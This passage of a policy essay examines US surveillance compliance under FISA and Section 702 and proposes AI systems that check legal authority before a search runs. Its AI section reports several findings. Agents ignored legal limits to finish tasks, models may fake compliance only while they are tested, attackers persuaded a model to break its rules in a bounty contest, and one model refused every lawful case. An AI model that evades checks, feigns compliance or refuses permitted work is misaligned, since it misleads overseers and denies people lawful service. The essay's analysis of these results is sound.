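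No check against the court's orders could detect a larger problem with the bulk programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that the statute had never authorized it, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2015. Throughout the programme, a check that an order existed would have found a current one, because the FISA court renewed the order about every 90 days.

The NSA was slower to build a comparable control for Section 702 data. In 2019 its inspector general reported that the agency still lacked a "necessary system control" and so risked running queries that broke the rules (Defense One, 2019). The NSA had identified the gap itself and was working on a replacement.

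### Court approval of each number

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked details of the programme, President Obama announced in January 2014 that a judge would have to approve each number before the NSA searched with it, except in an emergency. The court changed its orders the following month and also limited searches to two steps from the starting number, down from three. If each number had 75 contacts, that reduced the numbers a search could reach from about 427,000 to 5,700.

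The NSA searched with fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. ODNI counts 423 approved numbers in 2013 and 161 in 2014. The new requirement may have discouraged requests, but the programme was also under intense public criticism that year, so the figures can't show how much of the fall the requirement caused.

A court can review 161 numbers a year, or about three a week. Robert Litt, then ODNI's general counsel, doubted that it could review every search of Section 702 data. In testimony to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that emptywheel quotes, he said those searches were far more numerous and the court would be "extremely unhappy" to have to approve each one.

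In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which phone companies kept the records and gave the NSA only those within two steps of a search term that the court had approved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes an initial review in which the NSA confirmed that incoming records were "generally responsive" to the court's order. That review missed some records that the NSA had no right to receive, which companies had sent because of technical irregularities. In 2018 the NSA therefore deleted all the records it had obtained since 2015. It suspended the programme and began dismantling it in the summer of 2019.

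### What companies accepted after 2001

The wiretap law, 18 U.S.C. 2511, lets a company help with surveillance if it has received either a court order signed by a judge or a written certification from the Attorney General or certain other officials. The certification must state that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all statutory requirements, and that it needs the company's help. It must also specify the help and how long it will last. A company that acts within the terms of either document is protected from lawsuits. The law does not require the company to examine the evidence against the target.

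In October 2001 the NSA asked three companies to join the secret programme that President George W. Bush had just authorized, and all three agreed. A 2009 working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, which does not name the companies, says they began collecting data once they knew formal letters were on the way. In those letters, the NSA's director told them that the President had authorized the work and that the Attorney General had agreed it was legal. The agency had sent 147 such letters to five companies by December 2006.

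The letters came from the NSA, while the wiretap law calls for a certification from the Attorney General or another listed official. Some companies wanted more:

- Company C asked in 2003 for the Attorney General's written opinion and an instruction to comply. It received a letter with both a statement that the request was lawful and a direction to comply.
- Company F asked for a letter from the Attorney General, and in the end stayed out because it feared lawsuits.
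- Company G wanted to consult outside lawyers. The NSA dropped the request because it did not want to tell more people about the programme.

In March 2004 the White House Counsel approved the President's authorization in place of the Attorney General, after Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the bulk collection of internet records broke the law. According to the final report of the NSA Office of the Inspector General, it was the only authorization that neither the Attorney General nor a deputy signed. The NSA told the companies about the change in its next letters, which gave them a visible warning. The President ended the internet-records collection two weeks later, but companies A, B and C went on supplying the contents of phone calls until January 2007.

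The Attorney General sent these three companies certifications under the wiretap law in January 2006, a month after the New York Times revealed the programme and after the companies had been helping for more than four years. He certified that "no warrant or court order was or is required by law".

Around the same time, one phone company told the NSA that it no longer wanted to hand over call records unless a court compelled it. According to the agency's general counsel, this was why the government went to the FISA court, which issued the first phone-records order that May and set the rules that the alert list broke.

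The FBI also obtained phone records on weak assurances. Starting in 2003, its staff sent phone companies "exigent letters", which cited an emergency and often promised a subpoena that never came. DOJ OIG's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) found that staff had not documented whether the requests related to an open national security investigation. The FBI concluded that it had to delete records for hundreds of phone numbers.

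### Qwest, Yahoo and the immunity of 2008

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a phone company based in Denver. According to an account that Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive until 2002, gave through a lawyer in 2006, the government asked for customers' phone records in autumn 2001. Nacchio asked whether it had a warrant or other legal process, and he refused after learning that it had none and was reluctant to seek any. He could make this existence check without seeing the evidence.

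Company E in the inspector general's draft may be Qwest, because the NSA wanted Company E's call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's territory. But according to the draft, Company E's chief executive agreed to help and its general counsel later decided against it. This does not match Nacchio's account.

Companies found it harder to refuse once the law let the government compel them. In 2008, Yahoo argued that the stopgap law's directives violated the Fourth Amendment because no judge had approved the individual targets. After the FISA court ruled against Yahoo, the government threatened the company with a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied while it appealed. In August, the review court rejected the appeal, holding that the surveillance needed no warrant and was reasonable because of its safeguards.

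Companies that had cooperated without a court order faced dozens of lawsuits from customers. In July 2008 Congress protected them in the same act that created Section 702. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had a court order or a certification under the wiretap law. For help given between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, a written request to the company was enough if it indicated that the President had authorized the programme and that the programme had been "determined to be lawful". The act did not specify who had to make that determination, so a letter citing the White House Counsel could count. A federal judge dismissed most of the suits in 2009.

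Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had relied in good faith on official assurances about a secret programme they could not assess for themselves. This is a fair defence of a company that had no access to the intelligence, but it is weaker on whether a court order existed, because Nacchio had found that out by asking.

### How the two checks compare

| | NSA software block | Phone and internet companies |
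|---|---|---|
| What it checked | Whether the number was marked as approved | Whether the government had sent a suitable document |
| Who supplied the evidence | NSA officials, with court approval of each number from 2014 | The NSA, the Attorney General or a court |
| What refusal cost | A delay for the analyst | No known fine for refusing a voluntary request, but a threatened $250,000 a day for Yahoo |

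The software block was more consistent than the phone companies because the risk of lawsuits, fines or lost contracts did not affect whether it accepted a doubtful number. The companies' incentives favored cooperation, and the 2008 act strengthened them by removing most of the legal risk of having cooperated.

But the companies, unlike the block, could notice that a different official had approved the programme, ask for a legal opinion or take the dispute to a judge. They could also withhold something the NSA needed, whereas the agency owned the block and could change or remove it.

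## What an AI check would have to verify, tested on past violations

Supporters of *law-following AI* want software that understands the law well enough to recognise an illegal instruction and reliably refuses to follow it. It would be as consistent as the NSA's block and as able to question an instruction as the phone companies' lawyers.

### The case for AI that refuses illegal instructions

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws. Such an agent would still serve the person or office instructing it, but would refuse to break the law for them. The article calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

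Part of the argument is that some human officials refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed largely by AI that obeys such orders would lose that protection. Lawsuits are a weak substitute because immunity rules often shield officials and the state. They are even weaker for Section 702, since people rarely learn that the FBI has searched for their information.

Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that AI models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, and that future agents should be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them power.

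Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, which is another reason to act in advance. The National Security Division now reviews about 175 U.S. person queries a week. If agents ran a million a year, it would have more than 19,000 a week to review, and many of its findings would come long after someone had used the results.

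A warrant-checking AI is a modest version of this idea, because it applies one group of rules to one kind of task. It still faces most of the objections to the larger proposal, which remains at the research stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus.

### Unclear law, model errors and apparent compliance

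The law is often unclear even to the people who enforce it. The FBI and the National Security Division disagreed for years about what "reasonably likely" meant in the query standard, so in 2020 there was no agreed meaning for an AI to apply. If an agent is to consult lawyers in hard cases, the check must be able to return "unclear" as well as "yes" or "no".

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points out that an agent that aims to follow only the letter of the law may choose the nearest action the wording does not forbid. For example, if the system refuses an agent's search for the cousin in Ohio, the agent could retrieve the arms broker's whole mailbox and pick out the cousin's messages. An agent that followed the law's purpose would avoid this, but it would have to decide what that purpose was, and people disagree about a law's purpose much as they disagree about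 values.

Models also make mistakes when the rules are clear. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), leading models got all 43 straightforward eligibility scenarios right but failed on some rules with chains of exceptions. Which model failed on which test changed from one update to the next, so a checker that passed once might need retesting after an update. The FBI's rules also contain chains of exceptions. The ban on crime-only searches has an exception for litigation, and that exception requires a lawyer's approval.

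A checker can also fail by refusing everything. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave models the complete code of a set of rules for database records and asked them to classify 100 cases as legal or illegal. GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, rejected all 50 illegal cases and all 50 legal ones. Kimi-K2.6 accepted two of the legal ones. The rules were not statutes, and a different model or set-up might do much better, but the result shows why a test of a warrant-checking AI has to include plenty of lawful requests.

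Legal judgment is harder to score than either of these tasks. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites recent studies that disagree about how well models can do parts of a judge's work. He also warns that legal doctrine could become "increasingly centralized and brittle". A single checker would apply one reading of the query standard to every FBI search. That would end the differences between field offices, but a reading as lenient as the FBI's was in 2021 would produce the same mistake everywhere.

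Other tests measure whether agents obey rules that nobody has reminded them of. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents had to collect material from websites whose terms or instructions to automated visitors forbade it. With neutral prompts, they obeyed these rules less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put the task ahead of the legal limits. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents would break EU law in response to harmless requests, and identified a gap between current training and the reliability that legal work needs. These results are good evidence against expecting a general-purpose agent to look for a court order unprompted, but weaker evidence about a system built for that job.

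Even good test results would leave doubt, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance". She accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, citing precedents in Spanish and British law for entities that have duties without being legal persons. But she says no robust technical method can guarantee in advance that an advanced agent will obey.

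### A check outside the model

These objections are strongest against a design in which the same model proposes the search and decides whether it is legal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that putting a rule in a prompt does not enforce it. The model may propose an action, but a separate component must be able to deny it, change it or ask for authorization, and must keep evidence of the decision. The model's own judgment about what is allowed then serves as a first filter that reduces the number of bad requests.

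Uchibeke (2026) built a component of this kind, described in *Before the Tool Call*. He writes that today's agents "have passwords but no permission slips". His software intercepts each action, compares it with a written policy and signs a record of the result, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. Attackers in a contest with a $5,000 bounty talked the model into breaking the rules 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The contest is strong evidence that an external check can withstand persuasion, but not that it would let proper requests through, since a policy that blocked everything would also have stopped all 879 attempts.

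*Confidently Wrong* proposes a similar approach for legal rules, in which a language model helps write the rules in a formal language and a conventional program applies them. The program's results matched the benchmark's formal rules in all 225 scenarios. It would apply a badly translated rule just as consistently, so lawyers would have to check the translation.

For FISA, this suggests using a conventional program to check dates, names and approvals, a language model to look for problems in the facts, and a lawyer to decide the doubtful cases. Whoever drafts the requirement would still have to settle the details below.

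### Which acts trigger the check

A law that requires a check before each "query" would leave the same gap that the FBI's filter tool exposed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of technical methods, explains that the position of a check determines which operations it covers and which effects it can block. A check at the database would cover every tool that retrieves raw data, whatever the agency calls it.

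That position has a blind spot too, because a language model can answer questions about messages it has already retrieved. The law would need a second trigger at the point where an answer reaches the user. A workable list might include:

- retrieving raw data with any tool, including searches that an agent writes for itself
- opening the results of a search, where the law treats that as a separate step
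- giving an answer that singles out an American whom the request did not name
- adding a label that affects how long the agency keeps a message
- filing an application for an individual order, and starting surveillance under one.

Agents that write their own search terms also need a rule about what can authorize a search. *AIRGuard* (2026) proposes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent can use what it reads to inform its work, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize its actions. If the broker's mail mentions the cousin, that mention does not permit the agent to search for the cousin's name.

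Checking this often would take little time for simple comparisons. At 53 milliseconds each, a million checks would add a total of less than 15 hours of waiting across all users. Reviewing the facts would take much longer.

### Where the AI finds an authentic order

The FBI's search system currently accepts whatever lawyer's name the user types. An AI that accepted a typed docket number would have the same weakness, so the AI needs to check a copy of the order that the user cannot supply or alter.

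*Beyond OAuth* (2026) shows one way to do this for ordinary software. Each server attaches a cryptographic signature to its results, and the checking program drops any request that relies on a missing or invalid signature. The FISA court could sign its orders the same way. The check would then confirm that the court issued the document and that nobody has changed it since.

A signed copy held only by the FBI might be out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person and to the legal instruments that govern it. The paper distinguishes technical permission from legal authority. A password can show that an agent may open a database, but not whether anyone validly granted it the legal authority to do so. A registry under the court's control could record amendments, withdrawals and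 the supplemental orders in which judges sometimes put their conditions. It would also gather some of the government's most sensitive secrets in one place, so the check should receive only the fields it needs.

Someone would have to convert each order into those fields and would make mistakes, so the law should provide that the signed text prevails over the database version.

For Section 702, the drafter must name other records besides the court's document. The certification shows that the programme is lawful, the targeting record shows why the NSA chose the broker, and the approval form shows that a lawyer agreed to a search for the cousin. The FBI's current system is too old to store the approval form. DOJ OIG reports that the FBI plans to replace the system but has no precise date, so Congress has a chance to set requirements for the new one.

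### Which fields it compares

The FBI's internal auditors already compare most of the relevant fields, but they do it after the search. An AI check could use much of their list beforehand:

| Field | Compared with | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Search term | The approved form | Software |
| Approver | The list of people with authority to approve | Software |
| Date | The end dates of the approval and of the order or certification | Software |
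| Limits, such as a date range | The approved form | Software |
| U.S. person label | Known identifiers and the case file | Software in clear cases, otherwise a person |
| Purpose | The request and the case file | A person, with warnings from software |
| Supporting facts | The documents behind them | A person, with warnings from software |

The FBI has built something close to the label check. Its *Query Assistant*, a training tool scheduled for launch in August 2025, recognises identifiers such as American phone numbers and passport numbers, and prompts users to confirm a label that looks wrong. It also compares a proposed search with past violations and rates the risk as low, medium or high.

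The National Security Division faulted 18 searches for too few facts in the year to April 2025. In most of them, the FBI could not adequately connect the search term to a person under investigation, or could not connect that person to a foreign power. To catch such failures, a language model could ask for a document that supports each connection and warn a lawyer if one is missing, but deciding whether the document is convincing would still require judgment.

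### How it treats missing or expired authority

The check should normally refuse if it finds no valid authority. In the same year, staff ran two sensitive searches after the approvals had expired, which simple date checks would have caught. If an agent works for days, the check should run at each step, because an order that was valid when the task began may expire before the task ends.

Changes in the law are harder for an AI check to handle than end dates. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases that fell under either the old or the new version of a statute. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law ones. A gap remained in the later GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families.

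An AI check would have to apply the rules in force when a search was run, because the FBI's rules have changed often enough to affect the result. In the spring of 2024, an employee ran a search solely to find junk mail and mark it as unimportant. This broke the query standard, because the employee was not looking for foreign intelligence. The same search would have been allowed under the procedures that the court approved that September. An AI auditor that applied the September rules would have missed the violation. It would be safer for ordinary software to select the rules by date and give the model only the version that applies. Blycha and colleagues likewise want each act evaluated under the law in force at the time.

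The same software would have to recognise authority that remains valid after a statute is repealed, such as the current certification, and emergency approvals that last only seven days. If the registry is unavailable, the software should refuse the search unless someone's life may be in danger. In that case, it could run the search, alert a lawyer at once and require confirmation by a deadline. False claims of an emergency would still expose some messages, and the law would have to tolerate that.

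### Who handles refusals

In *Beyond OAuth*, when the system refuses an action, it tells the user which condition failed and asks whether to go ahead. That makes sense when the agent is spending the user's own money, but not when the rule exists to restrain the user. In the FBI's earlier software, for example, staff could open the results of a criminal search by clicking "Court order".

Refusals should therefore go to someone who did not request the search. For the few crime-only searches that the law allows, the FBI already has a lawyer approve the search and technical support staff run it. A lawyer could similarly review each refusal, with the system accepting a decision only from the lawyer's own account.

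How much the AI should tell the agent depends on what is wrong with the request. An agent who has misspelt a name needs to be told, and can then fix it in seconds. If the evidence is too weak, a detailed explanation may help the agent find better evidence, but it may also help the agent reword the same evidence until the check accepts it. For that reason, the lawyer should see every version the agent submits.

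Delay is a real problem. Witnesses told DOJ OIG that some requests for sensitive searches waited weeks or months for approval. A statute could set deadlines that depend on urgency, but an unanswered request should not count as approved, because an overworked office would then approve searches by falling behind.

### What it logs

To make a decision reviewable, the log would have to include the request, the versions of the order and the rules, each comparison and its result, and the name of anyone who overrode a refusal. It should also include refused requests, which the FBI's records of sensitive searches leave out.

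The log should also record each search term that an AI agent generates, including those whose results no person sees. It would then contain the names of many Americans, some of whom the FBI had no good reason to search for. Access to the log therefore needs its own limits, and analysts should not be able to search it for intelligence.

### Six past violations

The table applies the three checks to violations described earlier, on the assumption that the scope check can compare approvals by officials as well as court orders. "Misses" means the violation would have gone ahead.

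| Case | Existence check | Scope check | Facts check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter Page applications | Misses | Misses | Stops, if it covers records outside the Woods File |
| Donor batch | Misses | Misses | Stops all but eight terms |
| Accidental default searches | Misses | Stops, if users must choose the data | Stops, because nobody recorded any facts |
| Criminal searches without an order | Misses | Stops, if the stated purpose is true | May expose a false purpose |
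| Filter tool | Misses | Stops uses that lacked a required approval, if the filter triggers the check | Stops unsupported uses, if the filter triggers the check |
| Phone-records alert list | Misses | Stops | Needed only for wrongly approved numbers |

The existence check would have stopped none of the six violations, because in each case a genuine order or certification covered the programme. This is partly because of which cases were chosen. The NSA's warrantless collection after 2001 had no court order, so an existence check that accepted only court orders would have stopped it on the first day. A drafter should keep this check, which takes little effort, but a law that required nothing more would have changed little in the FBI's record since 2016.

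The alert list is the easiest case for a scope check, because software could have found every unapproved number by comparing two lists.

For the accidental searches, the check would compare the data the user chose with the data the system was about to search. The FBI's opt-in setting achieved much the same result without AI.

In the criminal searches, staff needed a court order only to read the results, so a check before the search would have come too early. A user who gave a false purpose would also have passed the scope check.

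If the filter tool had triggered the checks, a scope check would have found the missing approvals for searches about Americans after April 2024. Before that date, most such searches needed no approval, and only the missing written facts would have shown that they broke the rules.

In the donor case, the certification covered the analyst's stated purpose, so the problem was the factual basis for the search. A facts check would have had to examine what connected each donor to a foreign government. Under today's rules, a scope check would also catch a batch that no lawyer had approved, but if a lawyer had carelessly approved it, only the facts check could catch the problem.

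The Page applications are the hardest case. A check of the facts would have needed access to records outside the Woods File and the authority to delay an application while a lawyer read those records.

### How many refusals would be mistakes

Suppose agencies run a million queries a year and 1.5% are improper, which is close to the FBI's recent rate. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of the improper queries and wrongly refuses 2% of the proper ones. The 90% and 2% figures are assumptions, because nobody has published a test of such a system on real FBI queries.

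| | Allowed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper queries | 965,300 | 19,700 | 985,000 |
| Improper queries | 1,500 | 13,500 | 15,000 |
| Total | 966,800 | 33,200 | 1,000,000 |

The check stops 13,500 improper queries and misses 1,500. It also refuses 19,700 proper ones, so about 59% of its refusals are mistakes. That share is high, even though the check correctly allows 98% of proper queries, because proper queries far outnumber improper ones. The check still improves privacy considerably, reducing the improper share of the queries that go ahead from 1.5% to less than 0.2%.

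The same check's refusals would be much more accurate at an agency with more violations. At the 9.4% failure rate that auditors found at the FBI in 2021, only about 18% of refusals would be mistakes. A trial on old queries could therefore make a system look more useful than it would be now.

The average also combines easy checks with hard ones. Software could have found up to 106 of the 127 faulty queries in the year to April 2025 by comparing fields, and it should seldom be wrong about a missing approval. The other 21 concerned the facts or the written reasons. At that proportion, a million queries would include about 2,500 improper ones for a check of the facts and reasons to find. If that check caught 90% of them and made all 19,700 wrongful refusals, about nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes.

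Staff who learned that most refusals were wrong would probably start overriding them by habit. The drafter can reduce this risk by having a failed comparison block the search, while doubts about the facts go to the lawyer as a warning. At the FBI's 2025 volume of 7,413 queries, the assumed error rates would produce about five refusals a week, which lawyers could easily review. A million queries a year would produce nearly 640 a week.

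### Whether the check becomes a second rubber stamp

An AI's approval rate, like the FISA court's, is a very poor measure of how strict the check is, though critics of the court could fairly ask why a machine that approves almost everything would be any better. In the example, the AI allows 96.7% of queries while catching nine in ten of the improper ones.

A more serious worry is that people will stop thinking once a machine has approved a search. One FBI witness was concerned that the Query Assistant's scores might be inaccurate and that staff might rely on them unreasonably. The witness gave the example of an employee who dropped a proper search because the tool rated it high risk, but a low rating could just as easily reassure someone whose search was improper.

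The danger grows if AI also writes the justifications. According to DOJ OIG, the Query Assistant's developers were exploring machine learning to help users write them. With a drafting tool, staff might stop thinking about the standard as they write, and auditors could get a more polished version of the old menu of preset reasons. The tool could also produce a plausible paragraph for each of 19,000 donors in minutes. If similar models wrote and checked these paragraphs, both might well accept the same weak arguments.

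A drafter could require the employee to enter the facts before any AI tool suggests wording, and require the log to record which words the tool wrote. The check should also trace each claim to a document in the case file, as the Woods procedures do for FISA applications, so that good writing can't help an unsupported request.

Supporters can point out that software controls have worked before. Violations fell sharply after the FBI introduced its opt-in setting and its block on crime-only searches, and after the NSA blocked unapproved phone numbers.

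This is good evidence for the existence and scope checks. Those controls worked because each depended on something definite, such as a selected box or an approval mark, rather than on judging an argument. The FBI's menu of reasons was also a software control, but it failed to distinguish good reasons from bad ones, which a facts check would have to do.

The FBI could test a facts check before relying on it. The bureau keeps a repository of the improper searches that the government has reported to the FISA court. It could run the check on those searches, mixed with a much larger number of proper ones, to measure how many violations the check misses and how often it refuses proper searches.

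## Who audits the check and who can change it

An AI check would make mistakes, and officials could weaken it, so someone would have to audit it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, does most of the auditing of FBI searches. The FISA court has no investigators. Judge Walton told the Washington Post in 2013 that the court lacked the capacity to investigate violations and had to rely on what the government told it.

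### How a violation reaches the court

Under Rule 13 of the court's procedures, the government must notify a judge in writing as soon as it discovers that it has broken the law or gone beyond what the court approved. The notice must explain what happened, what the government is changing, and what it will do with any information it should not have. The rule does not cover violations that the government has not discovered.

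FBI staff had used the participants filter for about ten years before auditors from the National Security Division noticed it at one field office. If they had missed it, the court would have had no reason to ask about the filter.

The division's lawyers also represent the government before the court, but the division has still ruled against the FBI on important questions, including the donor searches and the filter. The division might find it harder to audit an AI check independently if its lawyers had helped write the rules.

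The other auditors are in worse condition. The FBI's internal audit office, which reviews searches alongside the division, lost its senior post in 2025 and had vacancies. The Justice Department's inspector general is independent of the FBI but reviews the programme only occasionally. In the latest review, from October 2025, the inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems with queries were "entirely in the past", according to VPNLab's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story.

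The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had no quorum since January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member. Its staff can still investigate, and they wrote the 2026 report on Section 702. But a staff report without a vote by members carries less weight on questions such as whether a statute authorises a programme. In 2014 a full Board told the public that the phone-records programme had no basis in the statute.

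### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

Congress and the public usually learn about serious violations from the court's yearly ruling. In its ruling of 17 March 2026, the court reportedly found that agencies' filter tools were running searches outside the rules. Congress received the classified ruling in April. In a letter to colleagues on 13 April, Wyden (2026) said the court had found "major compliance problems".

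Wyden then tried to make the ruling's release a condition of a 45-day extension of Section 702. On 30 April he settled for a letter from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the chair and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days. Wyden's office announced in May that the administration had ignored the request. On 3 June, Wyden told senators that he had left a classified letter about the ruling in the Senate's secure reading room. Senators could therefore learn the court's findings before they voted but could not discuss them in public.

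*Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the 180-day limit ran out on 13 September. In July, senators asked Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, in writing whether he would declassify the ruling by then, and he answered "Yes". Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, had said only that the government was "working arduously" on it.

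In a letter that WIRED reported on 26 October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. According to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), the ruling was still secret on 28 November. The government had not released it by early December.

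The government's general case for secrecy, which ODNI gave when it published earlier rulings, is that details of targets and techniques would help adversaries avoid detection. But it could presumably black out those details in this ruling too. The Justice Department is also appealing the parts of the ruling that limit its filter tools, according to a written question that Senator Alex Padilla put to Blanche. The government waited for its appeal to end before publishing the 2018 ruling, but Congress had not yet set the 180-day limit.

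The law sets a deadline for reviewing a ruling, and the administration has not announced that it has finished the review. Arguing that the deadline doesn't apply to publication would be a weak defence after Blanche's answer.

Two groups have sued for records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, requested the ruling in October and sued ODNI on 24 November after getting no response. EPIC calls the ruling the only legal document that allows the surveillance programme to continue. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, is suing for a wider set of records, including the FBI's correspondence with the FISA court. It reported that the FBI planned to begin with 128 pages in August. Such suits can take years, and agencies may withhold properly classified material, so neither suit is likely to inform Congress before it votes on renewal.

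Wyden has warned of a secret interpretation of the law, which some reports confused with the March ruling. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) says his warning concerns a different classified opinion.

Congress's right to attend the court's proceedings does not make up for late publication, partly because note-taking is banned. Grassley and Durbin, the two senior senators on the Judiciary Committee, objected to the ban. They said that staff with security clearances routinely keep classified notebooks in secure offices, and that they themselves knew of no obstacle to doing the same at the court.

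### What the court can do about violations

When the court finds a fault in a Section 702 package, FISA lets the government choose between correcting it within 30 days and stopping the affected collection. The judges have several other powers:

| Power | Known use |
|---|---|
| Refuse part of a package | FBI search procedures in 2018, drug certification in 2025 |
| Postpone approval | October 2021 |
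| Attach conditions | Approval of each phone number in 2009, quarterly statistics in 2025 |
| Order changes to software | Filter tools in March 2026, according to press reports |
| Exclude officials from its cases | FBI and Justice Department staff under review over FISA applications, in March 2020 |
| Refuse a whole year's Section 702 collection | None known |
| Hold an official in contempt | None known |

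A court can use its contempt power to punish people who disobey it or to fine them until they comply. In January 2009, after learning about the phone-records alert list, Walton asked the government whether he should act against those responsible, through contempt or by referring them to investigators. In March he chose to require the court's permission for each number.

Criminal contempt normally requires a wilful breach of a clear order, and most of the FBI's known violations look more like carelessness or confusion. That explains why the judges have not used it against individual analysts. It is a weaker reason for not acting against agencies that repeat a violation after the court has told them to stop, because a judge could fine an agency to force it to comply without proving that anyone acted in bad faith.

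The court's strongest threat, refusing the next yearly approval, has little force at present because Section 702 has lapsed and the government can't submit a new certification unless Congress restores the law. The judges can still enforce their orders under the existing certification, but appeals can delay them. If the court has suspended its order on the filter tools during the current appeal, as happened in 2018, the agencies can keep using the tools.

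The power to order software changes would be the most useful of these powers for an AI check. A judge could require an agency to correct a rule or switch off a tool that bypassed the check, but would first have to find out about the problem.

### What the 2026 memorandum says about control

On 5 June 2026, a week before Section 702 lapsed, President Trump signed a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the FBI director and the attorney general, among others. Four of its terms matter for a warrant-checking AI:

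- Agencies must not develop or use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".
- Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for meeting legal and privacy obligations.
- Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

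The memorandum therefore requires lawful use but does not require a system to look for a court order. It names no outside auditor. Agencies must report waivers to two White House advisers, and the intelligence agencies must send their proposed testing methods to White House officials for review. A final clause says the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. If an agency used AI to search illegally for the cousin in Ohio, the cousin would have to challenge the search under some other law.

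The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the directive as preserving clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. EPIC responds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Making agency heads responsible is sensible, but it works badly if they alone decide whether they have met their responsibilities.

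The ban on changes by suppliers would stop a company from weakening an AI check in a routine update, even by accident. It would also stop the company from repairing a fault, such as a misread exception, until the government agreed. The agency itself could still loosen the check, for example by asking the supplier to remove a refusal that kept interfering with one team's work. If the supplier did so and later had doubts, it could not restore the refusal on its own.

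### Whether a supplier may build in refusals

These terms followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. (Michael C. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official, not the former inspector general Michael Horowitz.)

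The Pentagon argued that a private company should not define which lawful purposes the government may pursue. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), Anthropic held that some uses were so harmful that no contract was worth enabling them. The government has good reason to want control, because a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation would put lives at risk. The case for the supplier is that a company should be free to decline work it considers wrong, and that its refusal can check officials who define "lawful" to suit themselves.

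Lawyers disagree with the administration more about the scope of the memorandum's wording than about its aim. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) read it as ending contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text refers to a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies but does not mention such limits directly, so it seems to allow a refusal that the government knew about and accepted before delivery. The memorandum also allows exceptions through waivers. Breaking Defense reported in June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it.

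A warrant check differs from Anthropic's two limits because it would refuse only searches that the law already forbids. In principle, a customer who wants AI for "all lawful purposes" loses nothing by accepting it. Deciding what is lawful is difficult, however, when the parties disagree. The FBI did not count uses of its participants filter as queries, and the Justice Department is now contesting the court's latest ruling on such tools. A supplier that followed the FBI's interpretation would have let those searches through. Following the court's interpretation instead would require knowing what it was, and the March ruling is classified.

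For that reason, neither the supplier nor the agency should have the final say. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits and write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. If Congress required a warrant check, a supplier that built one would be obeying a statute. The memorandum could not override that statute, since agencies must carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law". Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to respect limits on its own power. A statute would not remove that doubt, but it would give judges limits to enforce.

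### What an outside auditor would need to see

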